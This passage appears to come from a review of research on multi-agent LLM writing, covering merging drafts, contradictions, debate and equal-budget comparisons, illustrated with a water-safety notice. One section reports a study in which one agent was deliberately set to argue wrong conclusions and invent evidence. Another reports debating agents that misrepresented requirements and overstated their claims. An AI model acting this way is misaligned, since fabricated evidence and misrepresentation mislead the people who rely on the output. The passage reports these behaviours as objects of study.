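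Yet capping the model that rewrote the prompts at 2,000 output tokens lowered scores on four benchmarks by 3.46 points on average, and the capped system never beat the uncapped one. The loss is not much larger than the normal variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of two to five points on most of the tests. The texts were also instructions for a model, and people may have less patience with long documents. Still, the result is a reason to avoid cutting text off at an arbitrary point, as a cap on output tokens does. Giving the model a word target in the prompt lets it plan for the limit.

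Smaller models may also miss the target. In the study by Jiang, Liu and colleagues described earlier, some failed to reach an exact word count even after repeated, accurate feedback, although the best model nearly always succeeded. A program can count the words and prompt the model again.

A model may meet a word limit by shortening every point when it should drop some. With 200 words and 18 points, it could give each point 11 words instead of dropping eight points. "Safe to drink after laboratory clearance, expected Wednesday noon" fits, but it leaves out what residents should do in the meantime. A word limit works better together with a limit on the number of points.

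### A last pass that only cuts

The designer can also let the decision-maker write freely and then have a model shorten the result. An experiment on repeated self-revision suggests that revising does not have to make text longer. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise each of 50 machine learning abstracts ten times. They instructed it to make the writing clearer and more concise, add no new information, remove nothing important and leave good sentences alone.

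The text quickly settled. With the temperature at 0, the first pass changed about 6% of the characters, and on average the model returned an abstract completely unchanged after two or three passes. At the default temperature it kept making small changes for longer. Gemini 3.5 Flash then scored three versions of ten abstracts from 1 to 5:

| Version | Conciseness | Clarity | Faithfulness to the technical content |
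| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| After one pass | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| After ten passes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

These scores probably overstate the improvement. The first pass made the largest changes but raised conciseness by only 0.3 points, while the nine later passes, most of which changed little, raised it by 0.8. A judge that gives full marks on every criterion to a lightly edited text is probably responding to something other than the number of words. The sample is also small, and no human readers took part.

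In the study by Gooding and colleagues, models chose their own improvements, and texts with heavy insertions tended to get lower ratings. The text stabilised here, where the prompt ruled out new information. The instructions are a plausible reason for the difference, though the models are also two years apart and an abstract is much shorter than most documents.

For practical use, Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when the changes become negligible. They count an abstract as settled when two passes in a row each change less than 2% of the characters and less than 3% of the word count. A program can check this without another model call. However, the check only shows that the model has stopped editing, and the text may still be twice as long as it should be.

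Their prompt would leave most of the surplus in the merged water notice because it forbids removing important information. The model could still delete the three repeated points, which would cut the notice from 420 words to 360, and it might trim some phrases. But the eight surplus points are all true and useful to someone, so the model would have good reason to keep them. A prompt for cutting a merged text has to allow the removal of information and list the points the model must keep.

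The model shouldn't make that choice alone. Gooding and colleagues asked their three models to pick out the suggestions people had approved, and none did so reliably, even with examples. A model that can't tell a good edit from a poor one may delete the help for people who can't carry water and keep the web page with a map. The employee can prevent the worst mistakes by listing the points that must stay, including the drinking advice and the telephone number, and checking the shortened notice against that list before it goes out.

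## Inconsistency in merged text

The employee's list can confirm that the drinking advice and the telephone number are still in the shortened notice, but it can't show whether two sentences contradict each other. Merged text can be inconsistent in three ways:

| Kind of inconsistency | Example in the merged notice | What happens to residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictory claims | "The water is safe from 6 p.m. on Tuesday" at the top, and "do not drink it until a laboratory clears a sample" further down | Some of them drink the water 18 hours too early |
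| Shifting terms or voice | "Supply returns on Tuesday" in one paragraph and "normal service resumes on Wednesday" in another | They can't tell whether these are one event or two |
| Broken structure | "Collect bottled water from the places listed below", after the decision-maker has cut the list | They don't know where to go |

Broken structure is the easiest inconsistency to catch, since a program can flag words such as "below" and "above" for checking. Shifting terms come from drafts that use different words for the same thing, so putting a short list of agreed terms in every agent's prompt probably helps. Research on merging deals almost entirely with contradictory claims, which can appear even when each draft is consistent on its own.

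### Three consistent drafts, one contradictory notice

Suppose the water will be safe at 6 p.m. if the company has both repaired the pipe and received a clear test result by then, and not otherwise. Three new drafts give these answers:

| | Pipe repaired by 6 p.m. (P) | Clear test result by 6 p.m. (Q) | Water safe at 6 p.m. (R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft B | Yes | No | No |
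| Draft C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each draft is consistent by itself. But if the decision-maker keeps the claims that appear in most drafts, the merged notice will state that the pipe will be repaired, the test will be clear and the water won't be safe. These three claims can't all be true, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Comparing sentences in pairs wouldn't reveal it, because any two of the claims can be true together. A notice with ten claims has 45 pairs to check, but 120 groups of three.

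The dilemma isn't especially rare. Suppose each draft answers yes to P with probability $p$ and yes to Q with the same probability, all independently. The contradiction arises when the three drafts have the patterns of A, B and C in any of six orders, which has probability

$$6 \cdot p^2 \cdot p(1-p) \cdot p(1-p) = 6p^4(1-p)^2$$

Suppose three drafts each address two premises and a conclusion that is true exactly when both premises are. Each draft independently affirms each premise with probability $p$, otherwise denies it, and draws the conclusion that follows. If the merged text takes the majority position on each claim, it will affirm both premises but deny the conclusion with probability $6p^4(1-p)^2$. This probability is 9.4% when $p$ is one half and peaks at 13.2% when $p$ is two thirds. Drafts by the same model tend to share their errors, so this inconsistency should be less common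 in practice, but a long text contains many groups of linked claims where it could occur.

A cleverer voting rule doesn't remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule for combining such judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individually consistent drafts.
- It gives every draft equal weight.
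- It decides each claim only from the drafts' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

Requiring all the drafts to agree, for example, avoids the contradiction but leaves all three questions unanswered.

The theorem allows a model that merges whole drafts to avoid contradicting itself, because the model doesn't have to decide each claim separately. It can decide P and Q first and derive R from them, decide R and leave out the reasons, or return one draft unchanged. But deriving R from P and Q gives the notice "safe at 6 p.m.", which contradicts two of the three drafts, while starting with R gives "not safe", and the theorem doesn't establish which is true.

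The dilemma complicates the advice to list numbered points before writing. A list makes contradictions easier to see, but it also makes it tempting to vote on each point separately. The decision-maker should group the points that depend on one another and settle each group together.

### Keeping what several answers share

Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, treat disagreement among answers as a sign that the model may be inventing things. Their method, ConGrs (short for "consensus graphs"), takes several answers by one model to the same prompt and combines them in five steps:

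1. **Align.** An algorithm from biology, originally for comparing protein sequences, lines up the answers word by word.
2. **Find shared spans.** Each run of words that appears in every answer becomes a fixed point.
3. **Examine the differences.** Between fixed points, a second model compares the answers' wordings in pairs and groups those with the same meaning.
4. **Choose.** A program keeps each piece of text that appears in at least a set share of the answers.
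5. **Smooth.** The second model repairs the grammar and removes repetition, or declines to answer if only fragments are left.

They tested the method on biographies of 100 people, with five answers for each. The accuracy score is the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports, according to an LLM judge. A single answer by Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.68 on average. The combined answers did better, depending on how much agreement the program required:

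| Agreement required | Accuracy score | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Biographies written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of five answers | 0.70 | 20.8 | 7.0 | 93% |
| Three of five answers | 0.77 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 85% |

The stricter setting halved the number of incorrect claims but removed almost as many correct ones. Declining to answer also helps the method in comparisons with its rivals, because those comparisons count a refusal as fully accurate with no correct claims. The refusals were sensible, though, since the answers they replaced had an average accuracy of only 0.31 under the looser setting.

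Disagreement between answers was most informative when a question had no true answer. When asked for references to support false statements, Qwen answered 76% of the time. ConGrs, working from five answers, responded 11% of the time with its stricter setting, while a model that wrote a consensus text from the same five answers responded 33% of the time.

The smoothing step changed few claims. In a manual check of 100 biographies, Ghosh and colleagues found that the model had dropped five claims, altered two and added two. A final pass by one model may therefore be a fairly safe way to make terms and voice consistent once the content is settled.

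The method has two weaknesses for text like the water notice. The prompt in step 3 treats two passages as equivalent if one only adds minor details to the other, and the program keeps the longest version. If two drafts offer bottled water at the school and one adds "from 8 a.m.", the opening time goes into the notice as if both drafts supported it. Step 4 decides on each piece of text separately, so it could reproduce the discursive dilemma with drafts A, B and C.

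Ghosh and colleagues recommend this procedure only when the parts of a text can stand independently. For mathematics, they instead use disagreements between solutions to decide what to check. Where solutions diverge widely, the model checks each one up to that point, discards those with errors, and writes a new solution from the rest. Compared with majority voting, this raised accuracy on a standard set of problems from 68% to 70% for Qwen and from 59% to 65% for Llama-3.3-70B. In the failures where at least one of the five solutions was correct, the model had wrongly discarded every correct one.

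ConGrs also depends on the answers having similar wording. Biographies had about seven shared spans, averaging 7.7 words, but those in stories averaged only 2.3. Answers from an engineer, a resident and an editor would probably share even less wording.

### Settling opinions before writing

Disagreement between film critics isn't a sign that one of them is making things up, so a summary of their reviews shouldn't simply drop whatever they dispute. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate the decision about what the critics collectively think from the writing of the summary. A model first records whether each review is positive or negative about seven aspects of the film, such as plot, performances and pacing. A program then looks for the overall verdict that differs least from the reviews:

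$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; f\big(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)\big)$$

Here $K_i$ is the set of opinions in review $i$, $\omega$ is a possible verdict on all the aspects, $d$ counts the aspects on which $K_i$ and $\omega$ differ, and $f$ combines these distances, for instance by adding them. The designer can exclude impossible verdicts. Finally, a model that is not given the reviews turns the winning verdict into one sentence per aspect and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

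The power to exclude verdicts looks like an answer to the discursive dilemma. These are the distances for the three drafts of the notice, with $f$ as a simple sum:

| Verdict on P, Q, R | Distance from A | From B | From C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Yes, yes, no (contradictory) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

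The contradictory verdict wins unless it is excluded, in which case the three original drafts tie. Aghaebe and colleagues break ties by averaging, which gives two thirds for P and Q and one third for R. Rounding these to yes or no brings the contradiction back, but they are consistent as probabilities. The pipe will probably be repaired, the test will probably be clear, and the water will probably not be safe, because only one of the three drafts has both conditions met. So the contradiction appears only when the notice states uncertain things as facts.

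Aghaebe and colleagues tested the method on 914 films with about 94 short reviews each. They compared it with giving a model all the reviews and asking for a summary. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 for how well they showed disagreement among critics, and for how well the reviews supported their claims. In each cell, the first number is for direct summaries and the second for summaries of merged opinions:

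| Model | Showing disagreement | Support from the reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 → 6.4 | 2.2 → 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 → 6.8 | 5.0 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7 → 6.6 | 8.2 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.4 → 6.7 | 8.7 → 8.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 8.1 → 8.5 |

The Llama models often failed when they had to read dozens of reviews at once, and in one example both produced programming instructions instead of a summary. Their large gains therefore don't show that they got better at handling disagreement. The models that could do the task gained little, and GPT-5 became noticeably worse at showing disagreement.

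That loss makes sense, because the method mostly resolves disagreement before the model writes the summary. The writing prompt describes each aspect as either positive or negative, so the model can't report that, for example, a third of the critics loved the plot. If $f$ adds the distances and the designer excludes nothing, the winning verdict is the majority opinion on each aspect. For the film *The Words*, GPT-5 working directly from the reviews described what critics faulted and noted "some praise" for the performances. Working from merged opinions, it wrote that strong performances couldn't save a thin plot. That contrasts parts of the film and doesn't show that the critics disagreed, although the judge may have given credit for it.

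### Listing the contradictions first

The decision-maker can also look explicitly for conflicts before writing. *MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that answers questions with detailed explanations. One drafter writes a general answer, another looks for risks, and a third concentrates on data. The decision-maker is then prompted to identify where the drafts agree, where they contradict each other, and what valuable information appears in only one. In the merged draft, it must either state each contradiction objectively or take the side with stronger evidence.

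After the merge, one agent questions the draft, another defends it, a third checks the disputed claims from the model's own knowledge, and a judge accepts the draft, has it revised or orders a new plan. This can happen up to three times. Yao and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions with known answers, and GPT-4o graded the explanations out of 100. The results below are for StrategyQA, where the largest share of questions (72%) went through the whole procedure:

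| Method | Correct answers | Depth of explanation | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 81.3% | 84.5 | 80.9 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 83.7% | 89.5 | 85.4 |
| MAVEN, using DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 91.5 | 87.8 |

MAVEN produced better explanations but slightly fewer correct answers than Mixture-of-Agents. Yao and colleagues found that the questioning agent could make MAVEN overcorrect or avoid committing to an answer on easy questions. This is a drawback of looking for contradictions, because a text that presents two sides is less useful when one side is plainly wrong.

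It is hard to tell how much the list of contradictions helped, because no test removed it alone and none of the grades measured consistency specifically. The closest test removed the three different drafts, and this lowered accuracy on another set, TruthfulQA, from 90.0% to 88.3%. Removing the repeated checking lowered it further, to 87.0%.

The prompt is still a sensible starting point for a notice, since it would at least make the decision-maker write down the three answers about drinking water. But it doesn't specify when to report a conflict and when to resolve it. The notices also contain claims without evidence, so a model looking for the "stronger evidence" might choose the most confident wording. An agent checking claims from its own knowledge couldn't determine the laboratory's timing either.

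### When the correct answer is there but the merger misses it

A decision-maker has a better chance of resolving a conflict if it can see where each claim came from. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) built AggAgent for this purpose. Eight agents research the same question separately, and each leaves a long record of its searches, the pages it found and its reasoning. The merging agent starts with the eight answers, then searches the records for evidence on points where the answers differ.

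Merging worked better when the merger could investigate the records itself than when it saw only the final answers. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the average score across six sets of research tasks was 42.6 when the merger saw only the final answers, about 44 when it also received relevant passages picked out in advance, and 47.9 when it could investigate the records. Across the models tested, these investigations added an average of only 5.7% to the cost of the eight research runs.

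Lee and colleagues also examined cases in which at least one of the eight agents was right but the merged answer was wrong. They sorted these failures by hand into four types:

- **Retrieval:** the merger never found the decisive passage.
- **Interpretation:** it found the right information but misread or ignored it.
- **Conflict resolution:** plausible but wrong answers misled it.
- **Synthesis:** it had the right pieces but didn't combine them properly.

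Interpretation was the most common problem. It accounted for 13 of 19 failures on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, while each of the other types accounted for two. On DeepSearchQA, where answers are lists, interpretation accounted for about 58% of failures and synthesis for 19%. (The percentages for this set fit a total of 26 cases better than the 45 that Lee and colleagues report.)

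These labels come from one model, MiniMax-M2.5, and from questions with fixed answers. Interpretation and conflict resolution are also hard to separate, since the merging agent may ignore the right information because seven other agents contradict it. Still, the results suggest that giving the decision-maker the correct fact often isn't enough. For example, a model could read about the laboratory test in the engineer's draft and still write "safe at 6 p.m."

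### One misleading contributor

Most merging methods assume that every contributor is cooperative. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested Mixture-of-Agents with one agent that deliberately argued for the wrong conclusion and could invent evidence. In the worst case, this agent reduced the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 49.2% to 37.9%. The merging model scored 38.1% alone, so one deceptive agent out of six cancelled the benefit of the other five. In a milder test, the win rate fell by less than five points. Merging the answers with a larger model raised the overall scores, but the deceptive agent did about as much damage.

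The models were from 2024 and the agent was trying to mislead, so this isn't a good estimate of the harm from an ordinary mistake. Another of their tests, in which agents read a passage and advised a merging model that couldn't see it, comes closer. When one agent was told a wrong answer was correct and argued for it, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter merging model fell only from 97.4% to 96.4%. When the agent also attacked the right answer, accuracy fell to 87.8%. An honest error in one draft may therefore do limited harm when the other drafts are sound, but persuasive arguments against a correct claim are more dangerous. This is a reason to be careful with agents instructed to oppose whatever the others write.

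Wolf and colleagues also found an effective defence. A program sorts the answers into two groups by similarity of meaning and removes the smaller group before the merge. On AlpacaEval this restored the win rate to 50.2%. But the method removes minority answers even when they are right, so it could discard the only draft that mentions the laboratory.

### Resolving, omitting or reporting a conflict

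A decision-maker that finds a contradiction can choose one side, leave the subject out, or tell the reader about the disagreement. Choosing a side produces a clear text, but the choice is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. AggAgent can check research records, and the water company can telephone the laboratory. A model with only three drafts has to guess from how many drafts contain each claim and how convincing they sound.

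Leaving a doubtful date out of a biography is reasonable, but leaving out the drinking advice is not, because residents who read nothing about safety will probably assume that running water is safe.

Reporting the conflict suits a research report or a summary of film reviews, because readers want to know about the disagreement. It also suits the employee who approves the notice. That employee could use a tool like Microsoft's Model Council, which shows disagreements instead of merging them. But residents need an instruction that takes the uncertainty into account, such as "Do not drink tap water until we confirm that it is safe. We expect a laboratory result at noon on Wednesday."

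That wording follows the engineer's draft, although the other two disagree with it. If the editor is right, residents will have used bottled water for 18 hours longer than necessary. If the engineer is right and the notice gives 6 p.m. as the time the water will be safe, residents may drink contaminated water. Drinking contaminated water is so much worse that the cautious advice is better even if the engineer is probably wrong.

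A merging prompt can tell the decision-maker to resolve a conflict only when the task or a named source settles it, to use the cautious version when the conflict concerns safety, and to return a separate list of every conflict it found. The notice then stays short and consistent, and the employee knows from the list what to ask the laboratory.

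## Comparison with a single writer at equal cost

Three agents, two rounds of revision and a careful merge may give the water company a better notice than one call to a model would. They also cost many times as much, and the company could instead spend that budget on a single writer, meaning one model with one set of instructions. That model could think for longer, write several drafts or revise its own work. An equal-budget comparison tests which approach produces better text when both are allowed the same number of tokens or model calls.

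### Counting calls and tokens

Suppose the prompt, including all the facts for the notice, is 500 tokens long and each draft is 300. Writing a single draft then uses 800 tokens, counting both input and output. The table shows the total tokens when three agents each revise twice, reading all three of the latest drafts each time, and a decision-maker merges the results.

| Step | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
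| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First drafts | 3 | 1,500 | 900 |
| First revision | 3 | 4,200 | 900 |
| Second revision | 3 | 4,200 | 900 |
| Merge | 1 | 1,400 | 300 |
| Total | 10 | 11,300 | 3,000 |

The debate takes ten times as many calls as a single draft but almost 18 times as many tokens, because the agents repeatedly read earlier drafts. If the software puts the whole transcript into every prompt, each agent reads six earlier drafts before its second revision and the decision-maker reads nine. The total then rises to 18,800 tokens, as many as 23.5 single drafts would use. Having the agents critique one another's drafts before each revision would add 12 calls.

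Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a general formula for this cost. Let $r$ be the draft's share of the tokens in a single call, which is 300/800 or 0.375 for the notice. Leaving out the final decision, $N$ agents that revise $R$ times use as many tokens as $k$ independent drafts, where

$$k = N(R+1) + N^2 R\, r \quad \text{(reading only the latest drafts)}$$

$$k = N(R+1) + \tfrac{1}{2} N^2 R(R+1)\, r \quad \text{(reading the whole transcript)}$$

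The first line includes each agent's own last draft, which the original formula leaves out. For the notice, $k$ is about 16 or 19. Rereading raises $k$ more when the text is long and the prompt is short. With a 300-token prompt and a 2,700-token report, $r$ is 0.9 and $k$ rises to about 25 or 33.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured token use in teams of ten small agents that answered a mathematics problem and then revised their answers twice. When Qwen2.5-7B agents revised without seeing one another's work, the team read 3,060 tokens per problem and wrote 2,336. When the agents read one another's reasoning, the team wrote about as many tokens (2,428) but read 15,812.

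A comparison can therefore be equal by one measure and very unequal by another. When Ferreira and colleagues matched debates with independent answers, the two generated nearly the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Methods with the same token limit can also use very different numbers of tokens. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) let every method generate up to 960 tokens per question. On questions that combine several facts, three independent answers typically used between 26 and 117 tokens in total, depending on the model, while a debate used between 422 and 518.

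Budgets are hard to match exactly, but many conclusions don't require an exact match. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that a group shows an advantage only if it outperforms a single writer with at least as large a budget, and that it has no advantage if a single writer does as well with the same budget or less.

### What else the same budget could buy

The merged notice cost 14,300 tokens. A single writer could spend them in several ways:

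| Method | What 14,300 tokens buy | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More thinking | One notice, after up to 13,500 tokens of reasoning | The model may stop thinking early or never question its first idea |
| Best of N | 12 drafts and a judge that picks one | The judge may miss the best draft |
| Self-revision | One draft and 12 rewrites | The model may overlook the same fault every time |
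| Merging samples | 12 drafts and one merge | The merged text may be long or contradict itself |

Merging several independent drafts from one model is the most informative baseline for a debate that ends in a merge, because it leaves out only the step where agents read one another's drafts and revise. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends it for any output without a fixed answer. It is also a strong baseline, since Li and colleagues got better results from merging six samples from one strong model than from merging answers from six different models.

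It is hard to test how much more thinking helps a single writer, because the model may leave most of its token budget unused, which makes the comparison unfair. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning of Gemini 2.5 levelled off far below the number of tokens they had allowed. The model wrote more only after they added instructions to identify ambiguities and weigh interpretations.

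### Results on questions with fixed answers

The largest of these tests used the same arrangement as the water example, with three agents that answer and then revise twice. Ferreira and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives the average percentage correct for 23 small models.

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Nine answers and a vote |
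| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| General knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by three to seven points wherever there was much room to improve. It had no reliable advantage anywhere over nine independent answers, and it lost to them by 2.3 points on common sense. During the discussions, agents moved from wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as from right to wrong, the opposite of what Wynn and colleagues found, but independent answers produced as large a gain for less money. In a separate test with mixed teams, nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

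Two technical faults could easily have changed these conclusions. Some models reasoned at such length that the debate transcript filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The agents then returned blank answers, which counted as wrong. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than sampling, but the gap shrank to 0.1 after Ferreira and colleagues gave the models larger windows. On a set of very hard science questions, a limit on thinking tokens cut off some of the independent answers, which gave debate a lead of 3.2 points. When the researchers raised the limit, debate trailed by 0.6 points.

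Tran and Kiela instead gave each system the same number of thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They compared a single agent with five group designs, including debate, on questions that require several linked facts. With 100 thinking tokens, debate led the single agent by 37.0% to 29.0%, but the budget was too small for either to reason usefully. At all larger budgets, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. This way of counting favoured the groups, because the budget did not include the messages that agents read.

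Their explanation comes from information theory. Let $C$ be everything the single agent can read, $Y$ the right answer and $M$ the messages that agents in a group pass on. If the messages depend only on $C$, then

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The messages can lose details whenever one agent summarises for another, but they can't add any facts.

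The inequality assumes that a model makes perfect use of what it reads. Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered prompts, and Tran and Kiela expect groups of agents to become competitive on such prompts. A model may also need extra computation to use what it has read well, and debate is one way to provide it. Agents running on different models have different knowledge, so their messages can contain information that the first model neither read nor knew.

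Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with self-revision. In both conditions, all ten agents answered, revised twice and then voted. The only difference was whether they saw one another's answers and reasoning. The first three rows are for GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and the others are for difficult university-level questions.

| Questions and model | One answer | Debate | Revising separately |
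| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| University, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| University, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| University, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Separate revision scored higher in all six cases, at a third to a half of the cost. The largest gap was 27.6 points, for Ministral on GSM-Hard. The other gaps ranged from 1.7 to 6.0 points, and neither Llama result was statistically significant. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. They saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, and cutting it short may have made it harder to follow.

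Bertalanič and Fortuna also replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. With this change, Qwen answered 63.2% of GSM-Hard problems correctly, compared with 58.8% in the real debate. The unrelated reasoning may have contained useful examples of arithmetic, but the result makes it hard to attribute the debate's gain over a single answer to the agents learning from one another.

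Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern in a reanalysis of nine published studies. Groups beat a single answer in 123 of the comparisons that also included repeated sampling, but in 53 of these they no longer led when the single model could sample several answers. On average, groups scored 4.2 points below alternatives that used repeated samples or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average does not fairly represent the whole field.

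### Conditions in which groups do better

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 exam questions and varied the number of agents, rounds and layers. They measured cost as estimated processing time, which includes the time needed to move the model's weights in memory. These are the best results for each method at up to about 20 times the cost of one answer:

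| Method | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 64.3% |
| Ten answers and a vote | 68.7% |
| Debate (four agents, two rounds) | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents (five proposers, four layers) | 71.4% |

The margin of error on each figure is about three points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over voting could easily be chance, and Mixture-of-Agents' 2.7-point lead may be too. The group methods also had more settings to vary, which gave them more chances to produce a high score. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that sampling doesn't always win, especially at large budgets, where voting stopped improving after about ten answers. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets up to three times the cost of one answer.

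Wunderlich and colleagues found that repeated self-revision did worse than a single answer, although it was the best method in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study. Wunderlich and colleagues had one model revise one answer, while Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten agents revise separately and then vote. Much of the second method's success may have come from the vote.

Model size mattered more than the choice between these methods. A single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3%, while no group of 8-billion-parameter models reached 53%, even when the group cost more to run. A company considering three small agents should therefore also check the price of using one larger model.

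What designers tell the agents to do also makes a difference. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied a task close to the work of a critic. Two agents on different models discuss whether a response by a third model contains a mistake, and a judge decides. The researchers compared three kinds of instructions:

- **Competitive:** the agents take opposite sides and try to win. They misrepresented the requirements and made overconfident claims, and four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below their stronger member working alone.
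- **Consensus-seeking:** the agents try to agree. When one was much better than the other, it often gave up a correct judgment, and the pair performed close to the average of the two.
- **Collaborative:** the agents add missing evidence, accept valid points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. Software checks that their quotations match the source exactly.

Only collaborative pairs beat their stronger member on average, and they also beat single agents that used the same number of tokens for repeated sampling and voting. The scores combine the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. They give more weight to the first, so they favor thorough critics over cautious ones. Chen and colleagues tested only detection here, and a writer would still have had to fix the errors.

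These pairs could benefit from discussion because different models tend to make different mistakes. If the judge had always chosen the correct answer when either agent gave it, the pairs would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than their better member. These results don't directly contradict those of Ferreira and colleagues or Bertalanič and Fortuna, because most or all teams in those debates used copies of one model or had no such instructions about evidence.

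Debate can also help when no agent has all the facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five agents to choose among four candidates and gave each agent only part of the evidence, so that the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong candidate. The agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time after debate, while a vote over 30 separate answers was correct 1.0% of the time using nearly as many tokens. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens.

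Even with small models, no single method is always best. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi tested two models on two sets of questions. Debate did best in one of the four combinations, voting in two and a single answer in one.

### How far these results apply to prose

In most of these tests, the single model did well because its answers were combined by majority vote. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of nine answers will be correct 73% of the time, and no one has to judge the reasoning. Twelve drafts of a water notice can't be tallied this way, so a person or a model has to read them and choose one.

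The gain from choosing depends on how much the drafts differ in quality and how well the judge can tell. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. The chosen draft out of 12 will then be better than the average draft by about

$$1.63\,\rho\,\sigma$$

With a perfect judge, the gain is 1.63 standard deviations. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, it is about 0.8. But if the drafts are almost equally good, $\sigma$ is small and choosing the best one helps little, even with a perfect judge. Separate drafts by one model are often very similar, which may be why choosing among five drafts helped so little in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Debate helped much more in the same study, but it used three times as many drafts.

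Best-of-N is probably a weaker baseline for prose than voting is for exam questions. Debate may have an advantage over best-of-N because revision can improve every draft, while best-of-N only selects the best existing one. Self-revision and merging can also improve drafts, however, so debate has to outperform those methods too.

An agent that yields to the others on one part of a text can still keep the rest, so yielding on the tone of the opening sentence does little harm. But the time when the water becomes safe has one correct answer, so the findings about agents that abandon correct answers apply to it directly.

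The findings about cost apply fully to writing, and the cost problem is worse for long documents. The argument from information theory applies to facts but has very little bearing on style, since a model can have every fact in its prompt and still organise them badly. A fair test on prose also needs the same word limit for both, because LLM judges tend to favour longer texts and groups of agents have more material to include.

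### Evidence from writing tasks

Ferreira and colleagues also ran an equal-budget test on the biographies they had used to study personas. Among the claims that judges could check, 64.6% were correct in nine independent biographies, compared with 55.6% after debate. The 64.6% is the share of correct claims pooled from all nine biographies, which were never combined into one text, so the result is not a clear win for a single model.

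Nine biographies by one model should be about as accurate, on average, as one biography by that model, which scored 54.6%. Ferreira and colleagues attribute two points of the ten-point difference to varied temperature settings and the rest to having more biographies, which reduced the effect of unrepresentative drafts. They consider the comparison with debate more robust, since debate also pooled three biographies per person. But that comparison doesn't show that a reader would get a more accurate biography, because no judge had to pick one and no model had to merge them.

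Becker compared group discussion with a single model prompted to reason step by step, but the discussions used many more model calls. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, this makes the groups' failure on translation stronger evidence against them, while their advantage on complex questions could come from the extra computation.

In the discussions, agents with a central role and access to all the messages wrote more on the generation tasks, and agents that wrote long messages had more influence on the group's decision. Becker calls this monopolisation and found it particularly in summarising. If the resident's draft is twice as long as the engineer's, its points may dominate the merged notice just because it is longer. Limiting every agent to the same number of words would remove that advantage and also make the debate cheaper.

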